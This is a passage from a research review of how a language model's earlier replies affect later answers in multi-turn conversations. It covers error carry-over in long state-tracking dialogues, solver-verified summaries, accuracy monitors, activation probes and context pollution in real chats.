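Each model attempted the same problems in both conditions, so Şenol used a paired test, which ignores problems with the same result in both. For GPT-4o-mini, 14 problems remain, split 12 to 2. If the earlier replies made no difference, each of the 14 would be equally likely to favour either condition, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time. Testing three models makes it more likely that at least one will show such an uneven split by chance, and correcting for this raises the figure to 2.6%. The corrected figure is 0.4% for Mistral-7B and 12.5% for Llama-4 Scout.

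The Llama-4 Scout result is inconclusive. Its failures rose from two to seven when its replies stayed in the history, a larger proportional increase than GPT-4o-mini's rise from five to 15. But only seven problems had different outcomes in the two conditions, and a 6–1 split among them could easily be due to chance.

Mistral-7B often kept generating requests for more information after it had received every piece. Laban and colleagues emphasise the opposite error, guessing an answer too early. Mistral-7B's earlier requests had mostly been reasonable, so the error may have come from continuing a pattern in the conversation history, not from false facts in it.

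GPT-4o-mini scored 89.6% with user-only history, close to the 88.1% that Laban and colleagues reported when it received whole arithmetic problems. The selection of problems and the prompts differ, but the similarity suggests that splitting up the wording did little by itself to lower accuracy. Deleting the replies also made the input much like a single message containing all the pieces.

### The 100-turn dialogues

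For Study 2, Şenol built CDR-Stream, a set of artificial dialogues in which the facts keep changing. Their subjects are a budget, stock in several warehouses, the volumes of liquid in laboratory containers, and project milestones that depend on one another. In every turn, the user reports one or more events, such as a delivery, a transfer or a correction, and asks a question, which may be about a total, a difference, the largest value or the result of a hypothetical change. A program called a solver keeps an exact record and calculates the right answer for each turn.

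Harder questions later in the conversation would lower accuracy even if the conversation itself did no harm, so Şenol arranged the questions on a scale of 12 difficulty levels. Each step up the scale changes one thing, such as the number of events in a message or the amount of irrelevant text. Before the main experiment, Şenol tested each model on single-turn questions and used the scores to choose that model's easy, medium and hard levels. Easy questions were meant to give 75% to 92% accuracy, and hard ones 35% to 65%.

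GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B each received 30 dialogues. The difficulty stayed the same for all 100 turns in some dialogues and changed at scheduled points in others. The scores can't be used to rank the models, because the difficulty levels were set separately for each model and some models were not tested on every subject.

The following invented budget shows the two conditions. The user asks for the remaining balance after every message.

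| Turn | User's report | Correct balance | Model's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The budget for the office move is $900. | $900 | $900 |
| 2 | The van cost $240. | $660 | $660 |
| 3 | The boxes cost $85. | $575 | $575 |
| 4 | Correction: the van cost $204. | $611 | $539 |
| 5 | Cleaning cost $100. | $511 | ? |

On turn 4, the model subtracts the $36 difference when it should add it. With full history, its input on turn 5 contains the user's five reports and its own four replies. If it continues from its last reply, it answers $439. It could still reach the correct answer, $511, by recalculating from the reports, but it would have to detect that this is necessary.

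With the verified summary, the input on turn 5 is a line such as "van $204, boxes $85, balance $611", followed by the new report. One subtraction gives $511. The solver doesn't use the model's replies, so the mistake on turn 4 doesn't carry over to turn 5.

### Accuracy with the transcript and with the summary

| Model | Transcript, turns 1–5 | Transcript, turns 6–20 | Transcript, turns 21–100 | Summary, turns 21–100 |
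|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.71 |

With the transcript, accuracy fell from about 0.6 to about 0.1 within 20 turns. This also happened in the dialogues that stayed easy throughout, so harder questions cannot explain it. In those dialogues, accuracy over turns 21 to 100 was 0.10 to 0.14 with the transcript and 0.82 to 0.86 with the summary. The summary scores are within the range that Şenol had set for single easy questions, so models with a correct summary answered easy questions late in a conversation about as well as they would have outside a conversation.

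In dialogues that turned hard and then easy again, accuracy fell and then recovered with the summary, but never recovered with the transcript. Over all 100 turns, accuracy was between 0.52 and 0.59 higher with the summary than with the transcript for the three models.

Because Şenol compared every answer with the true state, much of the fall in accuracy could come from old errors carried forward. If a model had a 10% chance of making a lasting error each turn, its record would have only a 12% chance of being free of errors after 20 turns (0.9^20). The study doesn't separate the effect of old errors from that of new ones, including any caused by self-conditioning.

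It is also unclear whether the summary helped because it was correct, because it removed the earlier replies or because it was short. By turn 100, it had replaced tens of thousands of tokens with a few hundred, and it already contained the results of most of the calculation. Şenol included no user-only condition in Study 2, so the share of the collapse caused by the replies is unknown. The losses in Study 1 can't be used to estimate that share, because the tasks and two of the three models were different.

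Serval's counting experiment with Qwen3-8B tested the effect of supplying a correct state while keeping the full transcript. When irrelevant text came before each message, the count went wrong in 15 of 20 runs. When an exact reminder of the count also came before every message, it went wrong in none. The reminder worked better than neutral text of the same length. A correct state can therefore help even when the context gets no shorter, at least on a very simple task.

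Another part of the same experiment suggests that long transcripts mainly harm answers that depend on distant parts of the transcript. Over 400 steps without irrelevant text, Qwen3-8B processed the current record correctly more than 99% of the time. It also had to recognise repeated records. In the second half of the runs on one machine, it missed 28 of 160 repeats of records from 150 or 300 steps earlier, but only 4 of 100 repeats of records from 5 or 40 steps earlier.

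### Summaries that no solver has checked

Şenol recommends keeping a task's state outside the transcript wherever software can represent it explicitly, as in a ledger or an inventory. This is easy in the benchmark because a program generates the events and can record them exactly. In an ordinary chat, something has to turn "actually, the van was cheaper" into a ledger entry, and a mistake there would give every later turn a wrong state that looks authoritative. Şenol expects summaries written by models to be less effective than the solver's.

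Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, tested such summaries with newer models. Six models took over 739 tasks that GPT-5 had left unfinished. GPT-4.1 prepared a structured list of the facts, decisions and completed actions so far. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which the new model met every requirement.

| Model taking over | Recent messages only | Structured list by GPT-4.1 | Full history |
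|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7 | 52.1 | 57.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 41.1 | 50.2 | 52.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35.0 | 47.2 | 55.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 36.7 | 47.2 | 51.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 30.7 | 42.9 | 53.9 |
| Kimi K2 | 27.5 | 36.5 | 42.2 |

The list beat an equally long excerpt of recent messages, but all six models did best with the full history. This reverses the order in Study 2, most likely because GPT-4.1 left out or distorted some details that the solver would have recorded exactly. The tasks also differed, and the models were continuing GPT-5's work, so the history did not contain their own earlier mistakes.

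*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) found that a 250-word summary written before the question was known led to worse answers than the memory systems gave without it. A short summary has to leave things out, and its writer can't know which of them the user will ask about. When the transcript fit in the context window, working out the current state once the question was asked was good enough.

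### Why the warning signals stayed quiet

Software that runs a chatbot usually has no solver to tell it whether an answer is right. Şenol therefore tested three signals that can be calculated without the correct answer:

- Consistency is the rate at which several replies to the same input give the same answer.
- Coherence is high when a second language model finds no contradictions between consecutive steps of a reply's reasoning.
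- Stability is the similarity of the wording across several replies to the same input.

When GPT-4o-mini had the transcript, its accuracy fell from 0.61 in the first five turns to 0.08 in the last 20. Coherence fell by only 0.07, to 0.47, and stability rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Consistency fell more, from 0.79 to 0.64, but most of that drop came after most of the accuracy had already been lost. Between turns 6 and 15, consistency rose while accuracy halved.

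The budget example shows how this can happen. A model that wrongly takes the balance to be $539 can subtract $100 and get $439. Asked five times, it may give the same answer in nearly the same words, with no step contradicting the one before. All three signals describe the replies, but the error is in the starting balance.

Software that checks only a separate record of the conversation can miss errors in the model's answers. *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (2026) describes systems in which a solver checks whether the user's recorded constraints are compatible with one another. The constraints can be compatible even when the model's answer violates one of them, and in that case the solver doesn't detect the violation. Software can catch it by comparing the answer with the record, provided that the record is right.

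Şenol also tried drift detectors, which learn a signal's normal range and raise an alarm when the signal changes. With the transcript, the detectors had no normal period to learn from, because accuracy began falling at the start of every kind of dialogue. With the summary, the scheduled changes in difficulty were the only ones left to detect. For Llama-3 70B, a rule based on coherence raised an alarm in 11 of 18 dialogues in which the difficulty changed, but also in 6 of the 12 in which it didn't.

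The failure was partly due to the main monitor's design, which prevented it from raising an alarm before turn 40, although the first scheduled change came at turn 34. Şenol built a faster version after seeing the results, but it still detected only 5 to 8 of the 18 changes per model when it used coherence as its signal. Signals based on the model's uncertainty about each token, such as the entropy that Khalid and colleagues used to trigger resets, remain untested on these dialogues.

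### How much one conversation can reveal

Even a monitor that could see whether each answer was right would need many answers to distinguish a real decline from bad luck. Şenol derived the smallest drop in accuracy, δ, that such a monitor can reliably detect:

δ ≥ (z₁₋α σ₀ + z_β σ₁) / √(mW).

Here W is the number of recent turns in the average, and m is the number of conversations the monitor pools. σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single answer's correctness before and after the drop, and each equals √(p(1 − p)), where p is the accuracy in that period. The two z values depend on the chosen false-alarm and detection rates. For rates of 5% and 80%, they are 1.645 and 0.842.

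Suppose accuracy starts at 0.80 and the monitor averages the last 20 turns of one conversation. Then σ₀ is 0.4. A drop to 0.56 makes σ₁ about 0.496, and the right-hand side is

(1.645 × 0.4 + 0.842 × 0.496) / √20 ≈ 0.24.

A fall from 80% to 56%, or 24 percentage points, is therefore about the smallest that the monitor can reliably detect in a single check. If it checks after each of 67 turns, it needs a stricter threshold to keep false alarms rare, and the smallest detectable drop rises to 38 points. Pooling six conversations lowers the smallest drop detectable in a single check to 10 points. In simulations of the detectors Şenol actually used, one conversation was enough to detect only drops of about 50 points.

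These limits help explain why the detectors missed the scheduled changes, which lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 0.3. They don't explain why the detectors missed the larger collapse with the transcript. A monitor could have detected that collapse given the true accuracy and a healthy period for comparison, but it had neither.

### Long state tracking on newer models

The three models in Study 2 date from 2024 and early 2025, so the frontier models of late 2026 may not collapse in the same way. Şenol tried to include Gemma 4 31B, a newer open model, but even on the hardest levels available, it scored above the range intended for hard questions. That result concerns single questions, so it doesn't show how the model would do after 100 turns. Testing frontier models would require a harder scale.

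Newer models still lose accuracy as the number of changes grows. *Grid-Bench* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave six models a grid of about 250 cells, a set of rules and a list of events that move or alter the grid's contents. Each model had to write out the complete final grid without tools. GPT-5.6 Sol got the whole grid right in 95% of cases after one event, but in only 13% after 64 events.

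Independent mistakes would produce a fall at least this steep. A model that handled each event correctly 95% of the time would get through 64 events without an error in about 4% of cases, and 97% accuracy per event would raise that to about 14%. A grid also counts as wrong if even one cell is wrong. After 16 events, most of GPT-5.6 Sol's wrong grids had at most five wrong cells.

*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on longer inputs. In one task, three balls are hidden under five cups on each of many tables, and the model must say where the balls on one table end up after a long list of swaps. Frontier models found stated facts almost perfectly in inputs of 512,000 tokens, but at that length they often did no better than a simple guess on the cups task and two similar ones. Yen and colleagues told the models not to solve the tasks with code and used medium reasoning effort,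 so the results understate what the same models can do with tools.

Both benchmarks present everything in a single message, so the input contains none of the model's own replies. Keeping track of many changes is still hard in this setting, so part of the collapse in Study 2 may have causes other than those replies. Neither benchmark shows how a frontier model would perform over 100 turns of conversation.

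Models can complete long chains of dependent steps correctly, as gpt-oss-120b did when it produced correct MD5 codes. All the successful runs used one provider's servers. Pai and Xian found that the same model completed only two runs through another provider, and both were wrong. Providers also differ in whether their software passes the model's earlier reasoning back to it, and the model needed that reasoning to succeed.

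## Earlier information that models recall but do not apply

A model can answer wrongly because it fails to find information in the conversation, or because it finds the information but fails to use it. The best current models can copy a specified reply from a very long chat almost perfectly, so the second failure deserves separate study. Two experiments from autumn 2026 looked for it. One asked models to repeat an earlier question as well as answer it, and the other examined models' internal states while the models searched for hotels and restaurants.

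### Questions and clips carried over from earlier turns

Sun, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When History Helps and Hurts*, built a benchmark called ReTurn from short silent videos and audio recordings. In half of its 7,000 tasks, the last message refers to an earlier question and asks the model to answer it for a new clip. In the other half, the last message asks a new question about an earlier clip. If a(q, m) is the answer that clip m supports for question q, the right answers are

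a(earlier question, current clip) and a(current question, earlier clip).

Each of the two kinds of task has an easier and a harder version with the same right answer. An invented example about a coat shows all four.

| Version | Earlier turn | Last turn | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconfirm | Clip of a green coat: "What colour is the coat?" | New clip of a green coat: "Answer my first question for this clip." | Green |
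| Reground | Clip of a red coat: "What colour is the coat?" | New clip of a green coat: "Answer my first question for this clip." | Green |
| Retrieve | Clip of a green coat: "Where was this filmed?" | Clip of an empty street: "What colour is the coat in the first clip?" | Green |
| Rebind | Clip of a green coat: "Where was this filmed?" | Clip of a red coat: "What colour is the coat in the first clip?" | Green |

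A model that repeats its old answer gets Reconfirm right and Reground wrong. The conversations contain two or five turns with clips, and the models' own replies stay in the history. As a control, each model also receives the right question and the right clip in a single message.

Across 13 models, median accuracy on open questions was 93.7% in the control and 72.3% in conversation. In the five-turn conversations, the medians were 79.5% for Reconfirm, 48.5% for Reground, 78.9% for Retrieve and 19.9% for Rebind. These drops are probably larger than in ordinary use, because Sun and colleagues developed the tasks mainly with one model, Qwen3-Omni, and favoured questions that were easy alone but were measurably affected by earlier turns.

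### Recalling a question without applying it

In separate requests, Sun and colleagues asked three models to state the earlier question. They also reran the Reground tasks with the question repeated in the last message and again with the model's earlier answer replaced by neutral text. The table gives the percentages for open questions.

| Model | Recalled the question | Answered correctly | Correct with question restated | Correct with old answer neutralised |
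|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 96.8 | 81.8 | 95.2 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | 99.8 | 84.1 | 96.4 | 71.0 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 60.5 | 58.3 | 92.6 | 58.8 |

Forgetting the question can explain only a small part of the two Qwen models' errors. Qwen3-Omni failed to recall the question in 40 of 1,250 cases but gave 228 wrong answers. Even if all 40 were among the wrong answers, it could state the question in the other 188. Restating the question brought both Qwen models back to about their control accuracy. Poor recall may explain much more of MiniCPM-o 4.5's errors.

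The recall test shows whether a model can state a question when asked, but the model may still not retrieve that question while working on the new clip. The results therefore show that models can recall a question when asked and still fail to apply it, but not which step failed in each wrong answer.

The old answer, which is still in the history and is wrong for the new clip, does not seem to be the main cause of the errors. If it were, removing it should have helped about as much as restating the question. Instead, accuracy fell by 2.6 points for Qwen3-Omni and 13.1 for Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, and rose by 0.5 for MiniCPM-o 4.5. For Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, removing the old answer corrected 46 answers and made 209 correct ones wrong. The old answer may have contained a useful clue, since "red" suggests that the question was about a colour.

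Results on Reconfirm are further evidence that stale answers are not the only cause of errors. The old clip supports the right answer there, yet Qwen3-Omni's score still fell from 94.9% in the control to 84.8% in five-turn conversations. On Reground it fell to 72.5%, so a conflict with the old clip and answer does lower the score further. Neutralising the reply left the old clip in place, where it could still have misled the model.

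With multiple-choice questions, the model also has to carry over which letter stands for which option. In a sample of 128 Reground tasks, Qwen3-Omni got 57.8% right with neither the question nor the options repeated, 72.7% with the question repeated and 99.2% with the options repeated. The options may have helped partly by revealing what the question was about.

### Competing evidence and the model's own claims

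In Rebind, the last message states the whole question, so the model needs only the right clip to answer it. Sun and colleagues replaced the current clip with one that supported a different wrong answer, as if the red coat had become yellow. Qwen3-Omni's accuracy fell only from 52.6% to 51.7%, but the number of its answers that matched the replacement clip rose from 1 to 374 out of 1,024. This shift, which accuracy alone doesn't show, is strong evidence that the model was basing some answers on the current clip instead of the earlier one.

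The earlier clip was also less accessible than the earlier question. When Sun and colleagues asked a different question about that clip, Qwen3-Omni answered correctly 74.7% of the time in conversation and 92.1% of the time when it received the clip directly. Some Rebind errors may therefore come from lost detail about the clip.

A model can also rely on its own earlier claims instead of the evidence. In *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions*, the five older vision-language models answered questions about an image with and without the earlier dialogue. Without it, 21% to 25% of the objects they mentioned after the opening turns were not in the image's annotations. With it, the share rose from about 26% to between 30% and 32% in the first third of the conversation, then stayed near 30%.

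The share of objects in the image that the models mentioned also fell by 5.7 percentage points. A broader measure of error worsened too, but it counts missing objects as well as invented ones. Some of the examiner's questions in the dialogue assumed things that weren't in the image, so the model's earlier replies may not have caused the whole increase.

Newer text models also recall more than they apply. *MemUse* (2026) compares direct questions about earlier conversations with "natural integration", in which the model should use earlier information in an ordinary reply. The table shows scores when the context contains a summary of the earlier turns and when it contains all of them.

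| Model | Direct questions: summary | Direct questions: all turns | Natural integration: summary | Natural integration: all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 44.9 | 78.8 | 23.6 | 22.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.0 | 82.9 | 53.4 | 52.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.9 | 72.3 | 32.9 | 37.0 |

Giving the models every turn of the conversation raised recall by more than 30 points for each model but hardly changed natural integration. The test has only about 72 cases, so differences of a few points mean little. GPT-5.5 scored more than twice as high as GPT-4.1-mini on natural integration, despite similar recall. This suggests that models have become better at applying earlier information, although GPT-4.1-mini also belongs to a smaller class of model.

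### What a probe can show

Asking a model to recall something changes its task. Researchers can instead look for the information inside the model with a probe, a small classifier that they train on the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A linear probe has the form

ŷ = softmax(Wh + b),

where h is the list of activations at one layer and one position in the text, and W and b are weights learned from labelled examples. The output ŷ gives a probability for each possible label, such as "cheap" or "expensive" for the price of a hotel.

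In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe (a classifier that predicts a label from the model's activations) identified the right value in 73.9% of cases where the model had given a wrong one, against a chance rate of about 2%. The information was present, but the model may have had no way to read it as the probe did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that high probe accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the information, which may be left over from earlier processing.

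To test whether a model uses information, researchers have to change its activations and see whether the output changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that removing features that both the probe and the model relied on changed the model's outputs much more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found some activations in the middle layers that influenced the answer even though a probe could recover little about the count from them. The pattern was reversed in the final layer.

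A linear probe can also miss information that a more complex classifier would recover (*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, 2026), so a failed probe is weak evidence that the information is absent.

### Old and new values in booking dialogues

*Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) combined probes with interventions on eight models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral and OLMo 2 families. The models read dialogues in which a user looks for a hotel, restaurant or other service. In the booking tasks, the models then write a database query made of fields and values, such as "area: centre" and "price: cheap".

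Dokme and Heck describe a model's use of earlier turns as "append, select, deploy". If a user asks for a cheap hotel and later changes this to a moderately priced one, both price ranges remain in the history (append). The model then has to choose the current one (select) and put it in the query (deploy).

The probes gave the following results across the eight models. The F1 score penalises both missed and false detections, and its maximum is 1.

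| What the probe identified | Where it read the activations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which fields the user had specified | Just before the query | F1 of 0.75 to 0.81 |
| The exact value | At the user's original words | 96.1% to 99.3% |
| The exact value | Just before the query, three turns later | 18.2% to 31.3% |
| The exact value | After the experimenters supplied the field name | 61.8% to 94.2% |
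| Which of two values was current | Just before the query | 51.0% to 59.1%, with chance at 50% |

The high accuracy at the original words is partly trivial, because the activations there come from the value itself and later text cannot alter them. The result for the current value understates what the model could do. Llama 3.1 70B chose that value in 84.2% of the same test cases, so it had a way of selecting it that the probe did not detect.

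Some larger models were much better at selecting which information to use. Dokme and Heck tested models on pairs of dialogues that differed only in a final instruction to accept or ignore a change. A model passed a pair only if it chose correctly in both dialogues. Qwen2.5 7B passed 2.7% of the pairs, and Llama 3.1 70B passed 72.1%.

They then blocked the models' access to the words that had introduced a value. Accuracy fell from 47–61% to 20–24%, while blocking other text of the same length had almost no effect, so the models had been using the words that introduced the value.

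The paired dialogues also show whether an old value keeps its influence after the user has replaced it. For the original value v₁ and its replacement v₂, Dokme and Heck measured

z = log P(v₁) − log P(v₂).

Blocking the original mention lowered z by 14.66 on average when v₁ was still current and by 6.31 when the user had replaced it. The original mention therefore still affected the models' answers after the replacement, though less than before. A fall of 6.31 cuts the odds of v₁ against v₂ by a factor of about 550.

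This influence caused some errors. Of the 28 cases in which Qwen2.5 7B had used an outdated value in a query, blocking the old mention corrected 17, while blocking unrelated text corrected 3. For Llama 3.1 8B, blocking the old mention corrected 47 of 121. But when the user had mentioned both an old and a new value, such errors occurred in only about 4% of cases for Qwen and 14% for Llama.

### Missing fields and a controller that repairs queries

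Models also left fields out of their queries. Qwen2.5 7B did so 687 times in one set of simulated dialogues. In 197 of these cases, the probe indicated that the field was active, and the model did not favour a wrong value once it had the field name. These are the clearest examples of information that the model had but did not apply.

When Dokme and Heck added only the field name to the query, Qwen2.5 7B supplied the right value in 93.4% of those 197 cases, compared with 47.8% of the 230 cases where the probe had found little sign of the field. Part of this difference follows from how they sorted the cases, since they had already checked which value the model preferred when given the field name. The share of omissions in the clearest group ranged from 11% to 55% across seven models.

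Dokme and Heck built a controller to correct queries before the database receives them. It uses the probe to estimate the probability that the user has specified each field. The controller proposes adding a missing field when the probability is above 0.70 and deleting a field already in the query when it is below 0.50, but it keeps any field that the user's words support. It uses fixed rules to take values from the user's messages and doesn't need the model to generate more text.

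They compared it with a conventional state tracker, a separate small language model trained to list all the user's current requirements. Both methods were trained on the same 22,083 decision points. The table shows percentages averaged over five models.

| Method | Queries exactly right | Tasks completed | Correct queries left correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.8 | 27.2 | 100.0 |
| Trained state tracker | 54.9 | 37.2 | 65.4 |
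| Controller | 62.1 | 37.1 | 96.5 |
| True requirements supplied | 98.3 | 42.3 | – |

The controller matched the tracker on completed tasks and damaged far fewer correct queries. Its gain does not measure unused knowledge, because deleting invalid fields and values from the original queries achieved over 40% of the same improvement, raising the share of exactly correct queries to 44.5%. Nearly perfect queries raised task completion only to 42.3%, so most of the remaining failures came from other parts of the system.

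The controller raised the share of exact queries from 16.8% to 32.6% on dialogues written by people. It did especially poorly on the names of hotels, restaurants and attractions, because it looked for values only in the user's messages. Of the 1,576 names it missed, 64% appeared only in the assistant's messages, as happens when a user accepts a suggestion by saying "book it".

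## Real chats with the assistant's earlier replies removed

A message such as "book it" makes no sense without the assistant's previous reply, but a question on a new subject may need no history. How much a model gains from earlier replies in everyday use depends on how often people send each kind of message. Huang and colleagues studied this by having models answer the same requests from recorded chats with different parts of the history removed. They first published the work in February 2026 and have since revised it substantially.

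### Five versions of the same chat

The latest version uses 350 conversations of five to ten turns. Of these, 200 come from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 150 from ShareLM, which pools chats from several sources. The subjects include mathematics, programming, science, business, education and creative writing. Four models answered every message from the second turn onwards: Qwen3-4B, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.2. Each model answered with five different contexts:

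- the full history;
- the user-only history, with a placeholder for each reply;
- the last exchange, meaning the previous user message and the reply to it;
- all the user messages, with each reply cut to a one-sentence summary by the model being tested;
- the current message alone.

The user-only version also included an instruction that explained the placeholders and told the model to focus only on the latest message. The full-history version had no such instruction, so the two versions differ in more than the assistant's replies.

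GPT-5 then compared each answer with the one based on the full history. It chose a winner or declared a tie on answer quality and on whether the answer stayed on topic. The table shows how many of the four models performed comparably with the shorter context and the full history.

| Context | Comparable on quality | Comparable on staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| One-sentence summaries | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
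| Last exchange | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| User-only history | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Current message alone | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

"Comparable" is a generous standard because it includes cases where the full history won significantly more often, as long as the confidence intervals of the two win rates were no more than 10 percentage points apart. With 350 chats of this length, each interval extends about two points either side, so the win rates could differ by 13 to 15 points and still count as comparable. This allowance matters least for the summaries, which often beat the full history.

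Summaries and the last exchange used roughly an eighth as much context as the full history. The difference grows during a chat because the full history gets longer with every turn, while the shorter versions stay almost the same length. With 5,000 tokens, a developer could process four to six eight-turn chats using the shorter versions, but only one using the full history.

Summaries also made the new answers about 25% shorter. In one programming chat, the first reply was 36,000 characters of text and code. Three turns later, the user asked for a different function, and the model with the full history mostly reproduced the old one. When the model was given only a sentence about the first reply, it wrote the function the user had asked for.

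### How often a request depends on earlier turns

GPT-5 classified 36.4% of the later requests as self-contained, such as "Outline an unmade Wes Anderson film" after a question about a different director. Another 30.5% gave concrete feedback on an earlier reply, and 33.1% referred back without saying what to change. Removing the assistant's earlier replies made little difference on self-contained requests. Answers to both kinds of follow-up were generally better with the full history, but answers based only on the user's turns still won about 40% of comparisons for Qwen3-4B and 30% for GPT-5.2.

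Those wins are less surprising when the user's messages contain most of the task. In one chat, a user lists 18 disks for a storage system and later asks for a revised plan that puts redundancy ahead of speed. A model can write that plan from those two messages alone. In another chat, though, the user asks for references and then writes "The second one is not working." Without the earlier reply, the model can't identify which reference the user means.

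In a separate analysis of 150 WildChat conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5 identified which turns each request referred to. Huang and colleagues report that 40% of requests referred "at most" to the exchange just before them. Taken literally, that 40% includes the self-contained requests, and the other 60% referred to something further back. The last-exchange context would then have worked well for some other reason, perhaps because the latest reply often contains everything still in use, such as the current version of a program.

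In *The Prompt Is Not the Query*, Tannenbaum studied the same issue by examining users' messages without generating any answers. Among conversations with at least one explicit cue, such as a budget or a correction, the last message contained every kind of cue used in the conversation in only 26% of cases. Omissions were more common in longer conversations. In the commercial collection, the last message lacked a kind of cue from an earlier message in 36.5% of conversations with two user messages and in 72.2% of those with five or more.

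The second figure is close to the 63.6% of requests that GPT-5 classified as follow-ups in Huang and colleagues' chats, which all had at least five turns. But the two measures can differ on a particular message. If a user sets a budget for a laptop and later asks for a soup recipe, Tannenbaum's rules count the budget as missing, although the recipe doesn't depend on it. Tannenbaum's study is observational, so it shows where users put information but not whether leaving out the earlier messages would change the answer.

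In Tannenbaum's later experiment, which compared answers with and without the earlier turns, such labels predicted the effect poorly. Removing the history materially changed 31.0% of answers in conversations whose wording showed little dependence on earlier turns, 56.1% in the middle group and 48.4% in the group that showed the most. The effect also varied by source, with changes in 68.5% of answers in the commercial collection and 35.4% in the public one. A single percentage for "real conversations" therefore depends heavily on which conversations the researchers collected.

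### Context pollution

Earlier replies can also make a new answer worse, which Huang and colleagues call context pollution. Unlike self-conditioning, this can happen even when the earlier reply was correct, if the model reuses part of it where it doesn't belong.

In the main example, a user asks GPT-5.2 for a function that runs UMAP, a method for reducing data with many variables to a two-dimensional plot. The model's code measures the distance between data points with the Jaccard metric, which suits yes-or-no data. Two turns later, the user asks for t-SNE, another such method, by writing "Use TSNE instead." The model copies the Jaccard setting into the t-SNE code when it has the full history, but not when its earlier replies are removed. GPT-5 rated the code with the Jaccard setting 3 out of 10 and the code without it 8.

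The copied setting may not have broken the code. Huang and colleagues call it a bug because they say it is incompatible with the t-SNE solver in scikit-learn, the programming library used, but scikit-learn's t-SNE does accept the Jaccard metric. The example is still good evidence that details carry over from one reply to the next. It also shows a weakness of the scoring, because the judge reads programs without running them.

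A chat about charts for an Android app is a clearer case. GPT-5.2 invented the locations of several software components. The user objected and supplied the correct code. The model replied "You're right" and corrected the function names, but kept the invented locations. When its earlier replies were removed, it gave the correct locations.

In a longer chat, GPT-4 tried to fix a program that should have kept a population of ten individuals. Its repairs produced populations of two, then eight, then two again. The user then asked for a summary to paste into a new conversation. No one replayed this chat with the failed repairs removed, so the model might have failed even without them.

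Claude Haiku 4.5, instructed to count only clear harm and ignore normal continuity, found pollution in 14.3% of the turns it examined. These labels can't establish that the earlier reply caused the problem, because the answering model might have made the same mistake without it. Pairs of answers generated with and without the earlier replies are better evidence, but Huang and colleagues chose their examples from cases where removing the replies helped a great deal, so the examples provide little evidence of how often it helps.

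### Arithmetic with an objective score

To avoid relying on a judge, Huang and colleagues also used 103 of the sharded arithmetic problems from Laban and colleagues. After giving the model the last piece of each problem, they compared its answer with the known solution. They found that keeping the earlier replies could lower accuracy, which agrees with Şenol's paired test on 48 such problems.

In one problem, the user asks how many gallons of tea there were at the start of a party and says that 10 quarts remained. The user then reports that four students drank 1.5 quarts each, and GPT-5.2 correctly calculates 6 + 10 = 16 quarts, or 4 gallons. Next, the user says that 16 students drank 2 quarts each. The model calculates 32 + 10 = 42 quarts, or 10.5 gallons, leaving out the 6 quarts that the first four students drank. With its earlier replies removed, it correctly calculates 6 + 32 + 10 =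 48 quarts, or 12 gallons.

The model's earlier answer was correct for the information it had. Its mistake was to treat the second group of students as a replacement for the first. Sharded arithmetic favours removing replies because the user's messages always contain everything needed.

### The judge and the recorded replies

One of the researchers checked 80 of GPT-5's judgements by hand and agreed with 74 on quality and 75 on staying on topic. This is a small sample and one person's opinion, but the agreement suggests that GPT-5's choices were not arbitrary. GPT-5 might rate the style of GPT-5.2, a related model, more highly, but both answers in each comparison came from the same model, so this bias would not favour either context.

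A long history could distract the judge as well as the model, so Huang and colleagues repeated the comparisons with a judge that saw only the user's messages. With that judge, answers based on the user-only history often did as well as those based on the full history. But a judge that can't see the earlier replies may not notice when an answer fails to follow up on them.

They also hid the models' reasoning from the judge, which had seen it in the main experiment for every model except GPT-5.2, and got broadly similar results. This check doesn't address the limit on output length, however. Qwen3-4B could write at most 1,024 tokens per turn, and the judge criticized some of its answers for stopping mid-sentence. A shorter history might help such a model simply by making it write less, so that it finishes within the limit.

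The source of the earlier replies matters more. In the main experiment, the history contained the original chats' recorded replies, which came from GPT-4 in WildChat and from ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude in ShareLM. The DeepSeek model and GPT-OSS-20B did better with these replies than without them. When Huang and colleagues replaced the recorded replies with the models' own, both models did better with the user-only history. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-4B still gave better answers with the full history.

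Small models may benefit from text by stronger models that they could not have written themselves. But users wrote their messages in response to the recorded replies, so the messages may not fit the new ones. For example, "the second one" could refer to something that appears nowhere in the new history. Such a mismatch would make the model's own replies look less useful than they are. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

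The change of procedure also affects how to read the paper's versions. The February version used the models' own replies in 300 mostly technical chats and concluded that removing them often preserved quality. The latest version finds that removing replies modestly reduces quality, and its strongest results now come from using summaries and the last exchange. None of these comparisons separates the effect of the replies' content from the effect of their length. Li and colleagues later used filler text to do this.

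### Choosing when to omit the replies

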